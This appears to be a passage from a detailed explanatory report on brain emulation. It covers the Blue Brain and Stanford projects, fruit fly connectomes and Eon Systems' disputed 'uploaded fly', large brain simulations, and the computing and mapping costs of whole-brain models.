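### "Mission accomplished"

Blue Brain outlasted the Human Brain Project by a little over a year and closed at the end of 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* explains that "mission accomplished" meant overcoming most of the major obstacles to rebuilding mouse brains semi-automatically. The achievements it lists are mainly methods for placing cells, growing their branches, predicting connections and running the resulting model. This took more than 18 million lines of code, according to the project's summary of its work.

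This is believable as a claim about software, but the team's wording makes it easy to misread as a claim about brains. In its summary, the team describes algorithms for building "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain". In explaining its mission, it says that the models are averages, "not exact digital twins of a specific brain", and that less well-known areas of the mouse brain have only simplified models. One of the papers in *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* calls its wiring for the mouse cortex a "null model", a baseline that contains only known general rules so that scientists can see where the real thing differs. For the human brain, the team claims only an initial draft of a part.

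In 2025 the Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation, took over making the Blue Brain Project's software available. The institute offers virtual laboratories in which researchers can build and simulate pieces of brain tissue, potentially for any species, age or disease. This could answer the complaint that the models were too big for the questions people asked, because outsiders can now use them to study their own questions.

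### Stanford's Digital Brain Project

A new project at Stanford University aims to model the brain from recordings, without simulating its cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported its launch on 2 November. Over five years, the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people and use them to train a foundation model, a large neural network that can serve many purposes. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

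The plan comes to about 140 hours per person. In March, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduced a similar model from Meta, which used just over 1,000 hours from 720 people, or about an hour and a half each. Stanford's model should therefore have a much better chance of learning what distinguishes one person's brain from another's.

The team will use two kinds of scanner that make up for each other's weaknesses. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygen. It locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, but only slowly. The other scanner, a wearable helmet, detects the magnetic fields of the brain's electrical currents. It is accurate to a millisecond but poor at locating the source. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory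 judgments and describe what they experienced, in one scanner and then the other.

Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recordings. The researchers will then test it on conditions held out of the training data and on other laboratories' data, and compare it with simpler models. Blue Brain specified the cells, predicted the wiring and observed the resulting activity. Stanford's team starts with the activity, and the network's inner workings need not resemble the brain's. Even a network that made perfect predictions would therefore be a simulation in the sense used here.

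The boldest part of the plan is what Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) calls the super-resolution hypothesis. It holds that a model forced to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will end up more detailed than any of them, with a resolution rivalling that of electrodes inside the brain. This is possible up to a point, since two imprecise recordings can together pin down something that neither shows alone. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and many patterns of firing would look the same to both scanners. Only recordings from inside the skull could show that the model had found the right pattern, because a model with the wrong one could still predict new scans well.

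Other doubts apply to the whole approach, which several teams are pursuing at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity can also explain it, and whether an explanation would have to include the body. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick objects that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". *Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, warns that models with so many parameters may never yield anything as compact and usable as Newton's laws.

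Pavlick's objection is less damaging than it sounds, because an artificial network is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can copy the network, record every unit in it and change any connection, none of which they can do to a person. Centaur, the model of human choices, helped its makers improve a simpler theory in this way. But anything researchers learned from Stanford's network would remain a hypothesis about the brain until someone tested it in one.

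Some of the project's aims do not depend on explanation, since a doctor could use a correct answer without understanding it. Daniel Yamins, one of the project's leaders, told Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, that he wants to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. But the planned recordings are of undisturbed brains, and recordings alone do not show what causes what. Stanford's researchers could add stimulation, as the Princeton group did in worms, though on a coarser scale. For example, they could use the model to predict the effect of a magnetic pulse through the skull and then give that pulse to a volunteer. In mid-November 2026 they were still waiting for ethical approval to recruit anyone.

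## The fruit fly, from wiring map to simulated body

Researchers have traced the wiring of the whole brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, but nobody has recorded all of its neurons at work. Stanford's researchers, by contrast, plan to record human brains without tracing their wiring. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, more than 400 times as many as the worm's entire nervous system, and the fly can learn, find its way around and court a mate. In March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

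### Three maps

The first complete map of an adult fly's brain appeared in October 2024. It came from the FlyWire project and covers 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses in one female. The proofreading took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

This map ends at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that move the legs and wings. Two newer maps include the cord.

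| Map | Sex | Published | Neurons | Includes the nerve cord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | Female | October 2024 | 139,255 | No |
| Brain and Nerve Cord | Female | June 2026 | About 160,000 | Yes |
| Male central nervous system | Male | September 2026 | Over 166,000 | Yes |

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes the second map, which a team of 155 proofreaders worked on for about three and a half years. The map still has gaps. The tissue sample did not include the lamina, the first layer of processing behind the eye. The team has also identified the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses. On the sending side, 74% of the links lead to an identified neuron, but on the receiving side only 23% do. Even so, the relative numbers of synapses between types of neuron agreed well with earlier maps. The map is therefore probably a good guide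 to which types connect strongly, but a poorer guide to all the inputs a single neuron receives.

The male map also lacks the lamina. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the map the largest brain map so far by number of neurons and report 125 million connections. That is more than twice FlyWire's figure. The nerve cord adds only about 20,000 neurons, so the two projects probably counted connections differently.

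With several maps, researchers can begin to see how much individual flies differ. Mineault describes fly brains as highly stereotyped, with similar wiring from one fly to the next. If he is right, a model of an average fly misses less about any individual than a model of an average mammal would, because learning shapes less of the fly's wiring.

### Below the neck

About 1,300 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons carry signals back. A model of the brain alone can calculate the activity of the descending neurons, but someone then has to invent a way to translate that activity into leg movements. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the second map, described the earlier maps as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

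Her team wanted to know which neurons have the most control over the body. They scored about 24 billion pairs of neurons by calculating how strongly a steady signal from the first neuron would reach the second. In the calculation, the signal spreads through the map, and each connection is weighted by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses.

The strongest influences on motor neurons generally came from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Sensors in the throat, for example, mainly influence the throat's muscles. Long-range neurons link these local loops, and the brain regions involved in learning and navigation influence them only weakly. Wilson thinks local loops probably drive most of a fly's actions.

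If so, a model without a nerve cord lacks much of the control system as well as the last step before movement. The scores are provisional, though, because they ignore whether a connection excites or inhibits, and the team warns that they are no substitute for experiments. In the worm, measured signals often did not follow the wiring.

### One equation, 127,400 times

Philip Shiu and his colleagues had only the brain map when they built the model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, so they tested it mainly on feeding. The model covers the whole route from taste to movement because the neurons that taste sugar and the motor neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's tubular mouthpart, all connect within the brain.

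The model has 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with identical parameters. Only their connections differ. When neuron j spikes, neuron i receives a push of

w = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The sign depends on which neurotransmitter neuron j releases. Nobody has measured this for every cell, so Shiu and colleagues used software that predicts the transmitter from the microscope images. If more than half of a neuron's synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate, they treated the neuron as inhibitory. They treated all others as excitatory, even those that release the neuromodulators dopamine or serotonin.

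If one neuron makes 100 synapses on another, a spike in the first gives the second a push of 27.5 mV. The push fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, while the receiving cell's voltage changes with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. As a result, the voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 16% of the original push, or 4.3 mV. The cell needs 7 mV to fire, so a single spike would need about 162 synapses to make it fire. Most cells therefore fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

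Shiu and colleagues set their one free parameter to 0.275 mV so that MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, would fire at about 80% of its maximum rate when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. Raising or lowering the value by 30% reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, from 91% to 88% or 85%.

### Feeding and grooming

To imitate the taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at between 10 and 200 spikes a second. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest 455 did. With the sugar neurons firing at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring and not just on the size of the network.

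Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond to sugar, and that eight could drive MN9.

One prediction contradicted what researchers had believed about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which had seemed to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues then switched them on with light in living flies. The flies became less likely to extend the proboscis for weak sugar, but still extended it for strong sugar.

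Grooming was a more independent test, because the team had set the 0.275 mV constant using the feeding circuit. A fly brushes its antennae with its front legs when something disturbs them. Two groups of touch neurons in the antenna connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that helps to trigger this movement, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would strongly activate aBN1, which the direct connections alone would not suggest, and calcium imaging in living flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the other group also excites three inhibitory neurons that hold aBN1 back, but nobody had tested in a fly whether those neurons are the reason.

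The model's mistakes also suggest what it is missing. Every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron and so releases the feeding circuit. The model cannot reproduce this. It was also wrong about a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model leaves these out, as the worm models did.

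### What "91%" and "95%" measure

Both figures appeared in publicity for a virtual fly made by Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Shiu now works. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the fly "has 91% behavior accuracy". His cofounder, Alex Wissner-Gross, wrote in a post that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy" (quoted in Human Progress, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*).

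The 91% comes from 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, such as whether activating a certain neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis. The 95% most likely comes from the largest group of these, for which the team activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in the model and in living flies.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
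| Model predicted that they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types do nothing to the proboscis, so always predicting no extension would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that do cause extension, with one false alarm. It was also right on 84% of the 58 predictions outside this experiment.

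These are good results for such a simple model, but they are based on narrow questions about feeding and grooming, and Shiu and colleagues obtained them before the model had a body. They do not mean that a virtual fly does 91% of what a fly does, or moves with 91% accuracy. The model also contains about 91% of the brain's neurons, but this is a coincidence.

### A model of fly vision

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used training to set the neurons' parameters instead of giving every neuron the same ones. They fixed the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system and adjusted the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion. Neurons of the same type shared their values, as Sebastian Seung had suggested they might, so a network of tens of thousands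 of neurons needed only 734 free parameters.

The training used no recordings from flies. Yet the model's predictions matched recordings in dozens of experiments, according to the 2026 essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that the simulation accurately predicts which real neurons respond to different sights.

This is better evidence than matching behaviour would be, because it concerns individual cells inside the network. But the method works only if researchers know what a circuit is for. They can safely assume that this part of the visual system detects motion, but nobody could say so precisely what most of the brain does.

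### Eon's virtual fly

In Eon's video, a simulated fly walks across a sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Beside it, flickering dots form the shape of a fly's brain. On 8 March 2026, a couple of days after the video came out, Andregg posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Futurism reported that the company had let a simulated brain roam "inside a Matrix-like virtual environment".

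Two days later the company published a much more careful account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes an effort to join existing parts. The brain is Shiu's model. The body comes from Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*, and has 87 joints, with a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The two exchange signals in a loop. When the fly gets dusty, for example:

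1. The program activates the touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how the rest of the brain responds.
3. The program reads a few output neurons and finds that those for grooming are active.
4. The body moves its front legs for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Brain and body thus exchange signals about 67 times a second. Eon says that this may be too slow for some behaviours.

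Everything the brain does to the body passes through the third step, which relies on very few neurons.

| Behaviour | Neurons that Eon reads |
|---|---|
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Walking forward | oDN1 |
| Cleaning the antennae | Antennal descending neurons |
| Feeding | Proboscis motor neurons, mainly MN9 |

Choosing these neurons was reasonable because other laboratories had already linked them to these behaviours. But Eon's team set by hand how much a given amount of firing would change the fly's turning speed, for example, and they describe such settings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen". Andregg's reason, given in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, was that nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain FlyWire mapped, so Eon could not trace its motor neurons to the muscles.

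Once oDN1 is active, a controller that comes with the body, rather than the brain model, works out how to move the six legs. Engineers had trained that controller to imitate real flies. In a living fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this job, and Eon Systems simulates none of them. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict the car's path without simulating the engine. That is a fair description of the design, but the realistic gait in the video comes from the controller, which corresponds to the engine and contains no connectome.

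Vision contributes even less. Eon feeds the output of Lappalainen's model into the brain, but describes the resulting activity as "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. The simulated fly cannot yet flee from a looming object, although the right neurons respond to one in the model without a body. The simulation also largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger and arousal.

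### Was it an upload?

According to the essay that rejects Eon's claim, a short script could produce much the same video by making the simulated fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The original demonstrations of the simulated body included similar behaviour without a connectome.

This is right about the video but slightly undersells the brain model. A programmer would have to write the rule "if dust, groom", whereas in Eon's fly the link from dust to grooming runs through the mapped wiring. Shiu's test with shuffled connection strengths suggests that the equivalent link for sugar would disappear in a scrambled brain. But Shiu and colleagues had already shown all this in 2024. Eon connected the brain model to a simulated body in a closed loop, which is useful engineering but adds little evidence that the brain model is accurate.

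Andregg answers that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it, and so is any other model that includes some real anatomy. A milder form of this objection applies to the 2025 survey's original minimum for an emulation, since the brain model meets that minimum. But most people who read that someone has uploaded a fly will assume that the copy can do what the fly could.

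Shiu was more modest, saying in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that it was "fair to say that this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for researchers to agree on what would count as success.

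### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted the digital sphinx, the deliberately absurd model in which a worm's connectome makes a simulated fly walk.

The simulated fly's 148 body sensors send signals through random connections to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons detect in a worm. Activity spreads through the worm's wiring, which stays fixed. A separate artificial network, the decoder, converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. Brunton's team trained only this decoder, by rewarding it for matching the joint movements of real flies.

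A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for walking on six legs. The decoder must have learned those instructions. The team concluded that a model can closely reproduce an animal's behaviour without resembling its nervous system, and that training makes this easy to overlook.

They also suggested that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome. One of the paper's reviewers asked the team to run that comparison instead of asserting the result. Another noted that crawling in worms and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. Those circuits might not help with a behaviour such as steering by sight. These are fair criticisms of the explanation, but they don't make realistic walking evidence for a brain model, since any rhythm the circuits supplied was a worm's and not a fly's.

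It is harder to say how much of this applies to Eon. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning, the method behind the sphinx, to connect its parts. Srinivas Turaga, whose group at the Janelia Research Campus built the visual model, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon instead describes links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to check.

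If Eon's account is accurate, the sphinx undermines the evidence from the gait but not from the choice of behaviour. Trained software moves the legs in both models, so good walking is not evidence about the brain. But the sphinx's decoder can work with almost any activity the worm's neurons produce, whereas Eon's program reads particular neurons whose roles biologists had already established. A scrambled brain would probably not activate those neurons at the right moments. The simple script is the better objection to the choice of behaviour, since such choices are easy to make without a brain.

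### Does the right wiring help?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran the kind of comparison that the sphinx lacked. They turned the fly's connectome into a trainable network, taught it to walk and fly in a simulated body, and trained other networks in the same way. These are the errors in the direction the body faced, in degrees:

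| Network | Slow, straight walking | Faster walking with a sharp turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Connectome with its connections shuffled | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 13.9 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 125.4 |

The network with the fly's real wiring learned faster and was more accurate than the one with shuffled wiring, which suggests that the layout of the connections helps control a body. But the shuffled network's errors were only a few degrees larger, so someone watching the simulated fly walk might not be able to tell which network was controlling it.

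The trained network's success is also weaker evidence about how a real fly brain works because Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory, in line with earlier experiments. Glutamate can have either effect in a fly, but about 24% of the brain's neurons release it, so many connections in the trained network probably have the wrong sign. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory in their untrained model, bitter tastes stopped suppressing feeding, and false alarms in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. Training can apparently compensate for mistakes that would show up in an untrained model.

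### A test that a worm would fail

The release of the male map in September 2026 prompted many amateur demonstrations. Software engineer Alex Wormuth posted that he was training a fly brain to play the video game Doom, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*. Each frame stimulates sensory neurons, a program maps neural activity to the controls, and damage in the game activates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. Someone else had a fly playing Beat Saber, in which players slash at blocks in time to music.

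Mineault looked for the code behind such projects and found that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly was overtrained on one piece of music, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other tracks. Some projects added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and others changed the connectome's connection strengths through training. Mineault enjoyed the projects but wrote that in these cases "the connectome is beside the point".

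A reviewer of Tuthill and Brunton's paper asked a useful question about all these models. If the team had used a fly's brain and had not known that anything was wrong, how could they have found out from the finished model? Watching it walk would not have revealed the problem.

Changing the situation would help more. The Beat Saber fly failed as soon as the music changed, so builders should test a virtual fly with smells, obstacles and combinations of stimuli that they did not tune it for. They should also train shuffled and random brains the same way and report the results. If a scrambled brain performs as well as the real one, the behaviour is not evidence in favour of the wiring.

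The translation between brain and body also needs to come from measurements. Eon Systems suggests replacing its team's hand-chosen numbers with recordings of how the firing of descending neurons relates to a fly's movements. A more thorough alternative, now possible with the new maps, is to simulate the nerve cord and follow its motor neurons towards the muscles. Mineault calls this a potential game changer, but getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

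Researchers can also check the model's internal activity. A fly has a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful model should reproduce this moving patch without being trained to. It should also predict what happens when experimenters silence a neuron that nobody has silenced before. Shiu's model has passed silencing tests of this kind, though only for a few behaviours and without a body.

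Hunger would be a good test for a model that includes it. Hungry flies extend the proboscis for sugar, and their response changes once they have eaten. Eon's simulated fly has no hunger, so no biological mechanism would make it stop eating the banana.

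## Mouse and human brains, and the cost of scale

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fruit fly, and a person has about 86 billion. Since 2005 researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as these brains. But nobody has mapped every connection in a mammal's brain, so their programs had to generate the wiring.

### Simulations the size of a brain

The computational neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished one of the first simulations on the scale of the human brain in October 2005. Kulchenko's *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces his account. The model had 100 billion neurons and almost a thousand trillion synapses. Computing one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time. Even at one byte per synapse, storing the connections would have taken about a petabyte, so the program regenerated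 them at every step instead. The network produced rhythms like those in real brains, but according to Acamedia it had no plasticity, so it could not learn. The simulation was mainly useful for showing what computing resources a model of this size would need.

At IBM, Dharmendra Modha's group wanted large networks that could learn. Modha (2007) describes a model on the scale of a rat's cortex, with 55 million point neurons and 442 billion synapses whose strengths changed with experience. The program updated every neuron each millisecond but processed a synapse only when a spike arrived, so one simulated second took 9 seconds if the neurons fired once a second on average and 45 seconds if they fired five times. The model filled 8 terabytes of memory, or about 18 bytes per synapse.

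In November 2009 IBM announced a much bigger network, with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than in a cat's cortex. The largest runs were hundreds of times slower than a living brain, although Berkeley Lab, which took part in the work, called it the first "near real-time" simulation of that size.

Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project ran on an IBM computer, wrote to the company's chief technology officer and copied in journalists. He called the announcement a scam. He objected that IBM had used mere point neurons, and that anyone with a big enough computer could connect a billion of them.

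Markram was right that IBM had not simulated a cat's brain, but the main reason was the wiring, not the point neurons. IBM's program generated its wiring, and so did Blue Brain's. Shiu's fly model also uses point neurons, but it makes correct predictions because its wiring comes from a real fly. Modha's group had also been open about using point neurons, which its 2007 summary describes as "single-compartment".

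Medical Xpress (2013) reported a simulation of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. It used 82,944 processors and took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. The team connected the neurons at random because it was testing its software and the computer rather than a theory of the brain.

The K computer later ran a model of the human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the model had 68 billion neurons, about 40 times as many as the 2013 run, but only half as many synapses. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with very few inputs. Synapses take up most of a simulation's memory and time, so the cerebellum model was easier to run despite having far more neurons.

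A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has since simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), chips also used to train AI models. The team based the wiring on brain scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres across. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 44,000 such cubes, averaging nearly 2 million neurons each. The scans indicate roughly how strongly one cube connects to another, but a program had to choose which neurons connect. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that each simulated neuron also had only about 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain.

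After tuning, the Fudan model's simulated scan signals correlated at 0.75 with a person's real ones across the cortex. This is weak evidence that the model's wiring is accurate, because each signal averages about 2 million neurons.

The most detailed of the large runs came in November 2025, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications and the Allen Institute in Seattle led the work, which modeled the whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). According to the Allen Institute, each neuron is modeled as a tree of many compartments. Despite this detail, one simulated second took only about 32 seconds to compute, as Liarokapis (2025) reports in *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

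ScienceBlog's *A Virtual Mouse Brain Lights Up a New Frontier* names the two databases behind the model. One describes cell types, and the other shows which regions send axons to which. Neither lists individual synapses across the cortex, so the program had to generate them.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Times slower than real time | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | 10,000 | 4.3 million | Generated from typical anatomy |
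| IBM, rat scale, 2007 | 55 million | 442 billion | 8,000 | 9 at one spike per neuron per second | Generated |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 10,000 | Hundreds | Generated |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | 2,400 | Random |
| K computer, cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 80 | 578 | Generated from cell counts and distances |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 65 to 119 | Generated from brain scans |
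| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | 2,700 | 32 | Generated, guided by a map of regions |

Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the Fugaku work, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He thinks that simulations the size of a monkey's brain are now within reach, but that making them realistic would take far more experimental data.

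Researchers have tested smaller models more closely. In 2020 the Allen Institute modeled a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. It compared the model's firing rates and responses to moving stripes with recordings from real mice. A later study found that the model's electrical currents at different depths did not match the recordings, an error that checking firing rates alone would have missed. To correct it, researchers had to adjust connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

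### Computing a mouse

The 2025 survey estimates that simulating a mouse neuron and its synapses with a simple model takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives the requirements for running a whole brain in real time. A petaFLOP/s is a quadrillion calculations a second.

| | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
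|---|---|---|
| Calculation speed | 0.02 to 0.28 petaFLOP/s | 26 to 344 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes |

The survey rounds the calculation speed needed for the mouse model to 0.1 petaFLOP/s. One of the best GPUs of 2025 can calculate that fast, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take four to eight of them to hold the model. El Capitan, an American supercomputer with 1,740 petaFLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of memory, could on paper handle even the human model.

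Schons, who led the survey, elsewhere gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for a mouse, with the same amount of memory. The higher figure is probably for a program that updates every synapse at every step, which means 10,000 updates a second if each step lasts a tenth of a millisecond. If a program instead updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, as IBM's did, a synapse from a neuron that fires four times a second needs only four updates a second. Each of those updates takes more computation, but by the survey's estimate the method still cuts the total by a factor of about 100.

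Most of the remaining work is moving data. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the processor may do little more than an addition, but it first has to fetch that synapse's strength from memory. One neuron's spike can require thousands of these fetches.

The speed of calculation has grown much faster than the speed of moving data. According to the survey, peak calculation speed has tripled about every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to a 59,000-fold gain for calculation, but only 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for the links. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan calculates about 42,000 times as fast as a leading supercomputer of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

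The links between chips matter because neurons often send signals to neurons on other chips. Schons explains that in the Fudan run, the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. The team had assigned neurons to GPUs in a way that reduced this traffic, but no assignment can eliminate it because the brain has so many long connections.

Better software can reduce the memory and time that large simulations need. R&D World describes an improvement to NEST, the program behind the 2013 run. In the older version, each processor stored one bit for every neuron in the network, to record whether that neuron had any targets on that processor. For a human brain, these bits alone would take almost 11 gigabytes on every processor. The new version doesn't need them, and it cut the time to simulate one second of activity in a network of 0.52 billion neurons from 28.5 minutes to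 about five.

These estimates are for simple models that cannot form lasting memories and that leave out neuromodulators. If an emulation needed much finer detail, computing power could again become the obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 calculations a second, depending on the level of detail. But a simple mouse-sized model needs only a small cluster of GPUs, and researchers mainly lack the data to put in it.

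### Two cubic millimetres of cortex

The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain comes from MICrONS, a consortium that began work in 2016 with money from an American intelligence research agency. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, in 14 sessions over six days. They then killed the mouse and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with electron microscopes. The results, published in 2025, show the activity and wiring of the same cells, which no worm dataset does.

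The cube is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain and contains about 120,000 neurons. Software found 523 million synapses in it, or about 4,400 per neuron. The Fugaku model has about 2,700 per neuron, which is too few even on average. By January 2025 people had proofread the axons of just over 1,700 neurons, or 1.4% of those in the cube.

The human sample is similar in size. Surgeons removed it from a patient's temporal cortex during an epilepsy operation, and a team from Harvard and Google published the map in 2024. The map covers about 1.05 cubic millimetres and takes up 1.4 petabytes. Software identified about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses. Correcting one neuron took an expert more than three and a half hours, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells, or 0.65% of the neurons.

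The 2025 survey gives the size of this sample as 0.00007% of a human brain in one place and 0.000001% in another. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the sample's 1.05 cubic millimetres is about 0.00009% of it. The first figure is therefore roughly right, and the second is almost 90 times too small. A complete map would need more than a million samples of this size.

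### The price of a map

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on larval zebrafish has cost about $100. These are the totals if the same prices applied to bigger brains, along with two other prices for comparison:

| Price per neuron | Where the price comes from | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | Worm, 1986 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
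| $1,000 | Proofreading alone, rodent neurons | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent zebrafish work | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | The survey team's projection for about 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The $1,000 figure comes from Schons, and the last row from a chart by Zanichelli and colleagues. Rodent neurons cost more because they are bigger and branch more. A proofreader needs 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can need 40 hours for a mouse neuron. A whole mouse brain would take less than the 1.4 million person-years implied by 40 hours per neuron, because that figure is for large cells in the cortex. About three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simple.

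The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a more careful estimate for the mouse in 2023. Schons reports that it put imaging at $200 to $300 million and proofreading at $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

The 2025 survey cites the same study for a proofreading cost of over $1 billion and for the claim that proofreading makes up over 95% of the total cost. With imaging at $200 million or more, proofreading would have to cost at least $3.8 billion to reach 95%, so the $7 to $21 billion range is easier to believe.

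Proofreading has since become much cheaper, at least in tests. In 2025 Google Research introduced PATHFINDER, which assembles fragments of neurons into many possible shapes. A neural network trained on thousands of corrected neurons then scores how plausible each shape is. Google's team reported that people could proofread 84 times as much tissue in the same time. Dividing the Wellcome figure by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million.

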